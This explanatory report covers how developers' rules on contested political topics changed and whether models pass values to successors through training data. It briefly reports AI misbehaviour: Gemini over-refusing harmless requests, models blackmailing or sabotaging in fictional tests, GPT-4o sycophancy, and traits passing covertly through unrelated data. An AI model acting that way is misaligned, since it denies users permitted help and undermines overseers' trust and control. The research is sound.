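A researcher could separate the effects of raters and guidelines by having present-day raters judge the pairs of answers in an old dataset twice, once under the original guidelines and once under new ones. Training a separate copy of the same model on each set of ratings, including the original, would show the effect of each change. The pairs would have to include answers that take opposing positions, since otherwise even large changes in opinion might not affect the ratings. The researcher would also need to train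 several copies on each set to measure how much they differ by chance.

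## How have developers' rules on contested topics changed?

The published rules have changed less than the companies' explanations of them. Since 2024, OpenAI has told its models to present the main views on a contested question without pushing one. Later revisions mostly concern the exceptions, such as when a model should give a plain answer and when it may take a side. But even a few sentences of instructions can substantially change a model's answers. When New York Times reporters gave Grok successive xAI system prompts, most of its political answers shifted, though not all in the same direction.

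### OpenAI's Model Spec, 2024 to 2026

| | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding phrase | "inform, not influence" | "Seek the truth together" | "faithfulness to human intent" |
| The model's own view | no "personal opinions" | no stance on most moral questions | may take a side when asked |
| OpenAI's public reason for the version | transparency and public debate | "intellectual freedom" | more capable models need judgement where instructions run out |

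OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024. The draft sorted its instructions into broad objectives, firm rules, and defaults that developers and users could change. OpenAI thought firm rules were unsuitable for controversial topics, so it used defaults for those topics. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists two defaults that bear directly on politics: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

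The model had to use neutral language and give the strongest reasoning for each significant view, with more attention to views that had more support. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model should state the scientific consensus, but if the user persists, the approved reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. As exceptions to this neutrality, the model had to condemn genocide and affirm that Black lives matter. If an American user answered that all lives matter, it had to agree and add that people who reject the Black Lives Matter movement have used that phrase.

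The publication date does not reliably show when these rules began to affect ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the draft as guidance for its researchers and raters, and said that it had not yet used the document in that form. Parts of it came from internal documents that OpenAI had already used in training, so some of the rules predated the draft, while others had not yet influenced any model.

The Model Spec of February 12, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) kept the objective point of view but put more emphasis on the harm of refusing. In the 2024 draft, the main concern was that the model might influence people, although some refusals were already marked as bad answers, such as declining to discuss American presidents or to argue that Stalin was a good leader. The 2025 version described refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself a form of agenda", because silence favours the prevailing account.

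Two of OpenAI's examples show the change in emphasis. In 2024, OpenAI approved of telling a user who believed the Earth is flat, "I'm not here to persuade you!" In 2025, it rejected almost the same sentence as a reply to a user who wrote that taxes are bad and asked the model to change their mind. The two rulings are consistent, because only the second user had asked to be persuaded. Still, the newer example teaches raters to penalise a kind of reticence that the older one taught them to reward.

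Other examples in the 2025 version warn against moralising. In one, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI rejects a reply that brings up marginalised communities and social justice. It also rejects an answer about dog adoption as too moralistic. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that this could leave the model neutral on matters that some people find morally offensive. It argued that an assistant's purpose is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

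Under these rules, a model's answers can change as the culture does. The model should give each view attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", and acceptance changes over time. If a model followed acceptance alone and support for a policy rose from 30% to 60%, the share of the answer given to arguments for it would double, although nobody had edited the rule. The evidence requirement limits this effect on factual questions but does little on questions of value. Raters also have to decide which questions have "no moral ambiguity" and deserve a plain answer. OpenAI's examples include slavery as a settled question, but they don't specify when a once-contested question, such as same-sex marriage, becomes settled.

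The objectivity rule is also only a default. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model can instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model should then argue against the policy as if the view were its own. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Two services can therefore express opposite political views while using the same model version under the same Model Spec.

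### Later revisions

When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it said it would not write a blog post about every future update. Some later edits concern contested topics. By October 27, OpenAI (2025) had added an instruction to present less mainstream cultural, religious and political traditions with respect. In its example, which is about jirgas (councils of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan), the model should mention criticism of them on human rights grounds but shouldn't say that modern courts ought to replace them.

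Under another addition, the model may explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but it should avoid "blanket condemnation" and should not try to persuade the user. This softens the earlier instruction to answer plainly when no valid opposing view exists. The model can still write one-sided arguments on request. For example, the same version approves a requested paragraph that calls conversion therapy for gay and transgender people outdated and harmful.

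OpenAI also limited outside influence on ChatGPT, where the model must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that would stop users from forming informed opinions. Other companies may still customise the model's viewpoint in their own products.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recorded another update, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes don't mention politics, but many political questions contain a disputed premise. For example, a user who asks why immigrants commit more crime assumes that they do. The model's whole answer can seem to slant differently depending on whether it first challenges that assumption.

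The reorganisation of October 29, 2026 was much more visible. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions and need to understand human intentions and values, not only instructions. It arranged the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

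The clearest change for political questions is that OpenAI's model is now allowed to take a side when asked, though it should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In the earlier versions of the rules, OpenAI's approved response to a user who insisted on an answer was to pick at random. If developers train the next models on the new rule, those models could give firmer political answers on questionnaires, even if they lean the same way as before. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version, so tests from late 2026 may not show this change.

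OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The 2024 draft had already listed respect for social norms among its objectives. Like the reference to acceptance, the default ties the model's behaviour to a standard that changes while the wording stays the same. But norms of politeness and professional conduct are much less contentious than abortion, so the effect on political answers may be small.

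In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, raters and judging models will have to settle those cases, and the model's answers may change when the raters or judging models change.

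Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described such deletions as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz replied that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The disagreement shows why it is worth comparing the texts themselves, since a company may call an edit cosmetic in its summary when a reader considers it a change of values.

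### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic has changed the form of its rules more than OpenAI has. Its first public constitution, from May 2023, was a list of short principles for choosing between two answers. Anthropic took some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. The list included principles against racism and sexism. The model was also supposed to choose answers that people outside the West would find less offensive, and answers that didn't imply it had opinions of its own.

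In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay that explains the reasons for its rules. The essay compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, whose work calls for fairness and "professional reticence". By default, Claude should offer balanced information, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This default applies mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people dislike the answer.

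OpenAI and Anthropic now have similar defaults, but their rules differ when a user asks for the model's own view. OpenAI now lets its model take a side, while Anthropic lets Claude decline but admit that it has a view, which the 2023 principles discouraged. The same question could therefore get a position from one model and a refusal from the other, even if both followed their rules perfectly.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training, so the draft can't explain any change in the political answers of the company's existing models.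 Microsoft plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### The Gemini images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. It also drew popes and American founders as women or people of colour, and declined some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

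Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. By this account, the aim was sound but Google had applied it badly. Google had no detailed public rules for image generation at the time, so outsiders could not check whether it later changed its aim or only its tuning.

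Conservative critics saw the images as proof that Google had put ideology above historical fact. People who defended Google's aim pointed out that earlier image generators tended to depict doctors and executives as white men, and argued that a tool used worldwide should not repeat this pattern. Both sides could agree that the pictures of German soldiers were wrong, but they disagreed about whether Google should have tried to correct the model's defaults at all.

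In a text answer that also spread widely, Gemini said that one should not misgender the celebrity Caitlyn Jenner even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 includes almost the same question, and its approved answer is a plain "Yes", meaning that misgendering someone would be justified to prevent a nuclear war. OpenAI doesn't say where it got the example, but the resemblance suggests that one company's public embarrassment can affect another's written rules.

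### Government demands

The same example appears in President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, along with Gemini's images of popes and founders. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be factually accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

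The order applies only to federal purchases, and developers can comply partly by disclosing, for example, a system prompt, a specification or test results. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to collect documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards (a developer's summary of a model's design, uses and limits). Agencies also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a numerical limit on political bias, so much depends on how each agency interprets neutrality.

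Supporters argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for systems that distort facts to promote a social agenda, and that the order leaves private customers free to buy what they like. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, say the government is using its purchasing power to impose its own ideology. The order names DEI as a dogma but gives no example from the right. Critics also fear that companies will abandon work against real discrimination to protect their contracts, since selling one model to everyone is cheaper than maintaining a separate government version.

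The order cannot explain all of OpenAI's changes, because some came before it. OpenAI had told its models to be objective in May 2024, before Trump's re-election, and adopted "intellectual freedom" five months before he signed the order. OpenAI's additions by October 2025 could have been a response, but the text gives no evidence of that. Anticipated political pressure may have influenced the earlier revision, but OpenAI told TechCrunch in February 2025 that it was not trying to appease the new administration and had long believed in giving users more control.

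China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The government says the rules protect national security and the public interest. Critics call them censorship because they prevent chatbots from discussing events such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

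A technical document from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. A developer must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from complying by refusing everything that sounds political. Each company writes its own questions and has to keep them up to date, so a model's refusals can change from year to year under the same national rule.

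OpenAI's Model Spec uses Tiananmen Square as its example of a topic the model must discuss, and rejects an answer that describes only the square's cultural importance. A developer can't satisfy both this rule and China's rules with the same answer. If a Chinese and an American model come to answer such questions differently, the difference may come from law and company policy, even if both models learned from much of the same text.

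### What the Grok experiment isolates

Grok provides the clearest evidence that written instructions can shift a model's political answers. The New York Times tested Grok with system prompts from different dates and reported in September 2025 that the July 11 prompt moved more than half of Grok's 41 answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

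More than half of 41 questions means at least 21, and a third is about 14. An average over all the questions would therefore hide much of the change. If 21 answers moved one point to the right and 14 moved one point to the left, the average would move by only

*(21 − 14) / 41 ≈ 0.17 points*

even though 35 of the 41 answers had changed.

The counts alone are weak evidence of a general shift to the right. If each of the 35 answers were equally likely to move left or right, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time. The division by subject is harder to explain by chance. It also suggests that xAI did not fully control the effect of its instructions. Musk had complained that Grok was too left-wing, so the company is unlikely to have wanted more liberal answers on abortion.

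The experiment was strong because the reporters could return to old instructions and compare them directly. xAI released Grok 4 two days before the July 11 prompt, so comparing Grok's public answers from June and late July would have measured the combined effect of a new model and new instructions. By swapping the prompts, the reporters could show that rewriting the instructions was enough to change many answers without any new training text or raters.

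The results can't show how training shaped Grok's politics, because the reporters varied only the prompt, and every answer also depended on what the model had already learned. A differently trained model might have ignored the same sentence or reacted more strongly to it. A large effect from prompts also doesn't rule out a large effect from training, which could have put Grok well to the left of centre before any of these instructions moved it.

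The result also doesn't apply directly to the Model Spec, because OpenAI mainly uses the Spec to guide training, whereas a system prompt is included in every conversation. Researchers could give one model the 2024 and 2025 versions separately as instructions and compare its answers. That would measure how the model interprets the two texts, but training a model on each could have a larger or smaller effect.

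### What outsiders can see

A model's answers can change because the company has rewritten a rule or because it applies the same rule differently. The company can also change the reasons it gives publicly for a rule without changing the rule or how it is applied.

| Change | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| In the rule | OpenAI allows its model to take a side when asked | the exact wording, if the company publishes each version |
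| In how the company applies it | Google tunes Gemini to show a range of people and overshoots | the answers, but usually not the tuning |
| In the public reason | OpenAI begins to emphasise "intellectual freedom" | announcements and interviews, but not internal motives |

Rule changes are easiest to trace at OpenAI, which keeps dated versions of its Model Spec online. Anthropic's published constitutions allow a similar comparison. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an unauthorised edit. Outsiders still have to trust xAI that the published prompts are complete and current. Rater guidelines, which raters use to apply broad rules to individual cases, usually become public only through leaks.

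Applying the same rule differently can look exactly like changing the rule. OpenAI hardly altered its main instruction on objectivity between February and October 2025, yet by its own test the GPT-5 models showed less political bias than their predecessors. Better training under the same rule would be enough to explain this. Or OpenAI may have rewritten the unpublished guidelines that its raters used. The public text would look the same in either case.

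In February 2025, OpenAI tested how well its models followed the new Model Spec and found a significant improvement over its best system from the previous May. OpenAI thought policy changes explained some of the improvement but better alignment explained most of it. It didn't publish figures for how much each contributed.

A fairer test would also score the old model against the rules of its own time. Suppose the old model follows 65% of the new rules and the new model follows 85%. If the old model followed 75% of the old rules, 10 points of the 20-point gap would come from the change in OpenAI's rules and the other 10 from better compliance. This assumes that the two sets of test questions are equally hard. OpenAI has published its test questions for the 2025 version of the rules, but outsiders would have to write a matching set for the 2024 version.

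Changes in the reasons developers give publicly for their rules are easy to see but hard to interpret. OpenAI said it introduced the Model Spec in 2024 to be transparent and start a public conversation, then defended the 2025 version on grounds of intellectual freedom. In March 2026, it linked the document to its belief that more people should be able to understand and help shape AI. A company can hold all of these reasons at once.

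Readers have judged the same OpenAI rules very differently. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* described the February 2025 emphasis on neutrality as a response to heated complaints about ChatGPT's replies. Sherwood News' *Step aside Asimov, here are OpenAI's 50 laws of robotics* wrote that observers of American politics would find an instruction to be objective "laughable". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the same version, disagreed with many details but praised its "refreshing honesty and clarity". The review values a company that writes down what it is trying to do, so OpenAI could satisfy the reviewer by publishing its rules in full. The sceptics doubt that anyone can be neutral on such subjects, and only the models' answers could persuade them.

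## Do models pass their values on to their successors?

Researchers have shown that one model can pass preferences on to another, sometimes through data that seems unrelated to them. It is much less clear how much of a commercial chatbot's politics comes from its predecessors, because companies don't publish how much of their training data other models wrote, selected or graded.

### How one model shapes the next

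An update within a generation usually keeps the same pretrained model. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), related models share cultural defaults and a distribution of opinions, because these come from pretraining and later stages change only a small fraction of what the parameters store. Old values can therefore survive an update because nothing replaced them.

Each new generation is trained from scratch, so older models can influence it only through its data and ratings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training examples, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge answers. Example answers are the best-documented route. Bhatia and colleagues' Llama models, for instance, became more neutral after training on GPT-3.5's replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that generated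 text over-represents majority views and drops rarer ones, and that the loss compounds if each model learns from its predecessor's output.

Chatbot answers also reach new models by accident, because people post them online and web crawlers collect them. Chatbots can also influence new models less visibly, through their users. Someone who finds a chatbot's case for rent control convincing may later write an article making the same case, and a filter for AI-written text would let it through because a person wrote it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which chatbots, AI search tools and writing assistants influenced people's opinions. Such influence is not necessarily harmful or permanent.

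### The model inside the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the reward model keeps the original model's values. They gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-word answer. Those built on Meta's Llama put more weight on words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma put more weight on words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

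Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data to rule out different raters as the cause of the gap. The gap was widest at the start of training and took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely disappear. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs.

A company that builds its next reward model on its current chatbot could therefore pass on some of the chatbot's values even if it replaced every rater. Christian and colleagues didn't train chatbots with their reward models, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. Using a language model directly as a judge can have a similar effect. For example, Claude's ratings made the vintage model talkie less true to its period.

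### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal, even though it had never seen the instruction about owls.

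The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. When training could change all of a student's parameters, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. LoRA, a method that uses less computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, raised this to 87% with the smallest add-on. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed the preference on strongly.

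Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappears if the add-on is too small or too large. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every size. Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still matters for chatbots because their system prompts often change. A student trained with one system prompt named the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only about 13% with no prompt. The untrained model did so in 8.9%.

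Transfer is also much stronger between copies of the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained student models on number lists from teacher models related to them to varying degrees. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal was stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference in successful runs |
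|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Skills can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student trained only on a teacher's answers to general instructions. The teacher had the same base model and was good at counting letters. The student's letter-counting accuracy reached 59.8% in the best case, compared with 26.6% for a control. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

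A shared origin matters less if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which is a common way to train a small model from a larger one. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Two related experiments used data closer to what companies use. In one, the teacher model was told to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan and then answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed any answer that seemed to hint at the preference, but Feng, Springer and colleagues found that student models still acquired it. Later work suggests that the wording of the remaining answers contained faint traces of the preference.

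In the other experiment, the teacher helped select the training data but wrote none of it. The researchers took pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and kept those where an instruction to love owls made the teacher favor the preferred answer more, relative to the rejected one. Training on these pairs could give a student the preference for owls. A model that only helps choose training data might therefore pass on a preference through text that people wrote.

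These results make inheritance most plausible between updates that share a pretrained model, and they are weaker evidence about new generations. Most of the studies cover simple preferences for an animal, a country or a person. A position on abortion is more complicated, and nobody has shown that it can pass between models through lists of numbers.

### Chains of models trained on political posts

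A single transfer doesn't show what would happen over many generations. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, simulated 20 generations using tweets that American senators posted in 2021. They trained a small model on human tweets, had it write new ones, and added these and more human tweets to a pool. For each later generation, they took one of four fresh models, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, trained it on a sample from the pool and repeated the process.

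A larger Llama model rated every tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). Using these ratings, Kovač and colleagues made five starting sets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing half of the collection. The direction of the shift depended on the starting set:

| Lean of the human tweets | Change over the chain |
|---|---|
| Strongly left or strongly right | Moved towards the centre |
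| Moderately left | Moved further left |
| Moderately right | Crossed to the left |

The share of exactly neutral tweets rose steadily, the shares of extreme tweets on both sides fell, and the share of moderate tweets stayed about the same. The models mostly kept writing about politics, so the rise in neutral tweets doesn't mean they had changed the subject.

All of these shifts would occur if every chain moved towards the same point, slightly left of centre. Suppose that point were 42 and each chain moved halfway there. A chain starting at 10 would end at 26, one at 46 would end at 44, one at 52 would end at 47 and one at 90 would end at 66. When Kovač and colleagues excluded neutral tweets from the average, the point of least movement was further left. They suggest that the models tend both to write neutral tweets and to drift left.

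Research on how people pass on languages could explain such a resting point. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe a mathematical result about chains in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. If the learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the chain ends up reflecting what they expected before seeing any data. A chain of language models would similarly drift towards the habits of its base model, although a steady supply of human text would limit this drift.

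An older experiment fits this account because it used a different base model, which drifted in the opposite direction. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started with GPT-2 and 1,518 American news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. Before training, 46.8% of GPT-2's continuations leaned right and 47.9% were centrist. After training on the balanced set, 53.7% leaned right, and this rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation of training on the model's own articles. In one example, "undocumented immigrants" in the original became "illegal immigrants".

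Mixing 10% of real articles into each round reversed the rise, and 41.9% of articles leaned right after ten generations. But when Wang and colleagues began with only centrist articles, the same remedy didn't stop the centrist share from growing. The figures for later generations are doubtful because the text became repetitive and eventually incoherent, while the classifier had been trained on normal news articles.

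Together, the two studies suggest that which way training on AI text shifts a model's politics depends on the base model and on the human text left in the mix. The amount of AI text matters too. On a general collection of tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of quality or diversity when one-sixteenth of the new posts came from models. The loss grew until the share reached about half. They also found that the properties of text from one site seldom affected what models wrote in the style of another, so a large number of AI posts on Reddit might hardly change how models write encyclopedia entries.

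Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that real models learn from many others rather than from a single predecessor, and that people may refuse to use a model that writes badly. They tested only small models, English text and American politics, and they trained the models only to imitate examples. Commercial developers also use ratings and written rules, which could strengthen the move towards neutrality or reverse it.

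### A simple illustration of inheritance

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a new model takes 70% of its position on some issue from current culture and 30% from its predecessor:

*new model = 0.7 × culture + 0.3 × previous model*

If culture and the previous model both start at 0 and culture then jumps to 1, the next three models will be at 0.70, 0.91 and 0.97. Inheritance delays the change, but each generation closes 70% of the remaining gap.

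Now let culture move towards the model as well. Suppose that people take half of their position from the current model and half from everything else, such as events, arguments and each other:

*culture = 0.5 × outside influences + 0.5 × previous model*

The previous model now shapes the new one both directly and through the people it influenced. Its total weight is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, more than double the original 0.3. The table shows a fashion that lasts for three generations and then ends.

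| Generation | Outside influences | Model, if people ignore it | Model, if people take half from it | Culture, if people take half from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

At first, the model and the culture slow each other's adoption of the fashion. After the fashion ends outside, they also slow each other's move away from it, and three generations later the model is still at 0.20 instead of 0.03. The result depends heavily on how much people take from the model. If they took 5% instead of half, the old model's total weight would be only 33.5%.

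In this version, the fashion always fades because outside influences pull culture back. Without those influences, it can last permanently. Suppose a fashion has moved culture to 1 while the model is still at 0. If each new model then moves people halfway from their current position to its own, and nothing else moves them, the model and the culture both settle at 0.82.

### The lock-in hypothesis

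Qiu and colleagues study this kind of feedback in more detail. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives dwindle. They hypothesize that people and language models will eventually lock in false beliefs by repeating one another's views.

In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes noisy measurements, each of which makes their estimate slightly more certain. The users report their current beliefs to the AI, which combines them and sends back the result. The users treat the result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier reports. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

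The outcome depends on how much certainty survives the round trip. If the AI gives each user's reported certainty a weight of *a*, and each user gives the AI's a weight of *b*, the group locks in a false belief when

*number of users × a × b > 1*

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, so the borrowed certainty fades and everyone reaches the truth through new measurements. With both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, so the borrowed certainty quadruples on every round trip. New evidence accumulates far more slowly, and the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate based largely on its early errors.

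Having millions of users may not be enough for a chatbot to meet the condition because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' certainty instead of adding it up, *a* is 1 divided by the number of users, and the condition becomes *b* > 1. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's stated certainty more than their own. The model also leaves out things that could correct an error, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinion.

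Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process with 100 artificial users and an artificial authority, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The users debated four topics from a Reddit forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised their beliefs and the users updated their own after consulting it. On every topic, the group's beliefs lost most of their diversity and ended near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

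The simulation shows that feedback can produce convergence, but it is weak evidence about people. Because one language model played every part, the group may have converged partly on that model's own opinions. The simulated users also received no new evidence, an omission Qiu and colleagues want to correct in later work.

### Diversity in real conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with a free version of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree of broader and narrower groups, and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

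Their main measure of diversity depends on how closely two randomly chosen concepts are related. It ranges from 0, if the two are always identical, to 1, if they are always unrelated. If the whole tree contained a million concepts and the smallest group containing both always had a thousand members, diversity would be 0.5.

If newer models reinforce their users' existing ideas, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. Qiu and colleagues checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the dates when the site switched versions, since most other influences change gradually. For moral, political and religious concepts, they found a significant downward turn at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

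Other results are mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. At the later GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, some alternative measures showed no clear change. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, time and other factors. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

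Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. They say they haven't ruled out every other explanation and don't know why diversity fell when new versions arrived. A new version might attract different users or be better at particular tasks, which would change what people write about without changing what they believe. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

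The study also measured the range of concepts in users' messages, not the range of users' opinions. People could discuss fewer subjects and still disagree about them. It doesn't show that the newer models had learned from earlier users, either. OpenAI listed the same training cutoff, September 2021, for the successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so its users could have influenced those models only through post-training.

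## Can a written specification hold values steady?

A written specification can keep values only partly steady. It gives a developer the same standard for training each new model, and it lets outsiders see when that standard changes. But people and other models must turn it into training examples and scores, and their interpretation can change even if the text doesn't.

### How a specification enters training

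One way a written specification can shape a model is through training examples and ratings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, does this. A model answers potentially harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, the developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judging model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developer uses these choices as preference data for further training.

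Anthropic has since added to this method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude wrote scenarios where a user faces an ethical dilemma, drafted advice for the user, then rewrote the advice with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on this advice cut the rate of harmful actions, such as blackmail and sabotage, from 22% to about 1% in fictional tests. Without the rewriting, the rate fell only to 19%, so most of the benefit came from revising the advice against the constitution. However, an existing Claude model did the rewriting, so its reading of the constitution shaped the examples used to train the new model.

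Anthropic also trains models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that follow it. These look like ordinary pretraining text, and the model trains on them before it sees example conversations. Other researchers call this stage alignment midtraining. Training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about the rules before it answers. First, a model is given the relevant rules and writes answers whose reasoning refers to them. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains a new model on the results, so that it has to recall the rules. In later training, a judging model with access to the rules scores the new model's answers. OpenAI considers the technique helpful but not a complete solution.

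### The case for a written anchor

Raters leave and public opinion changes, but a developer can apply the same written specification to every new model. OpenAI argues that published rules limit change because any change has to be explicit. To make a model treat a subject differently, someone has to edit a sentence, and critics can then quote both versions. If there were no specification, thousands of ratings could produce the same change without anyone deciding on it.

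A written specification also makes it easier to tell a fault from a deliberate change in policy. For example, OpenAI could hardly defend GPT-4o's sycophancy as intended, because the Model Spec already discouraged it.

OpenAI thinks more capable models still need written rules. A capable model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem, but intelligence alone can't settle how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the limits lie, and the public would have nothing specific to dispute.

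There is also evidence that the text affects behaviour. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that recalled the constitution more accurately also behaved better in the blackmail test, and the benefit lasted through later training. But these tests measured safety, so they don't show that a constitution can keep a model's answers about abortion or immigration the same for years.

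A written specification can fail to hold values steady in four ways. The developer can amend it, readers can come to interpret its words differently, its clauses can conflict or leave gaps, and training can fail to make the model follow it.

### Amending the text

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly and doesn't intend it to stay fixed. It usually writes the rules to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, so they can guide the next release but aren't meant to hold values in place for a decade.

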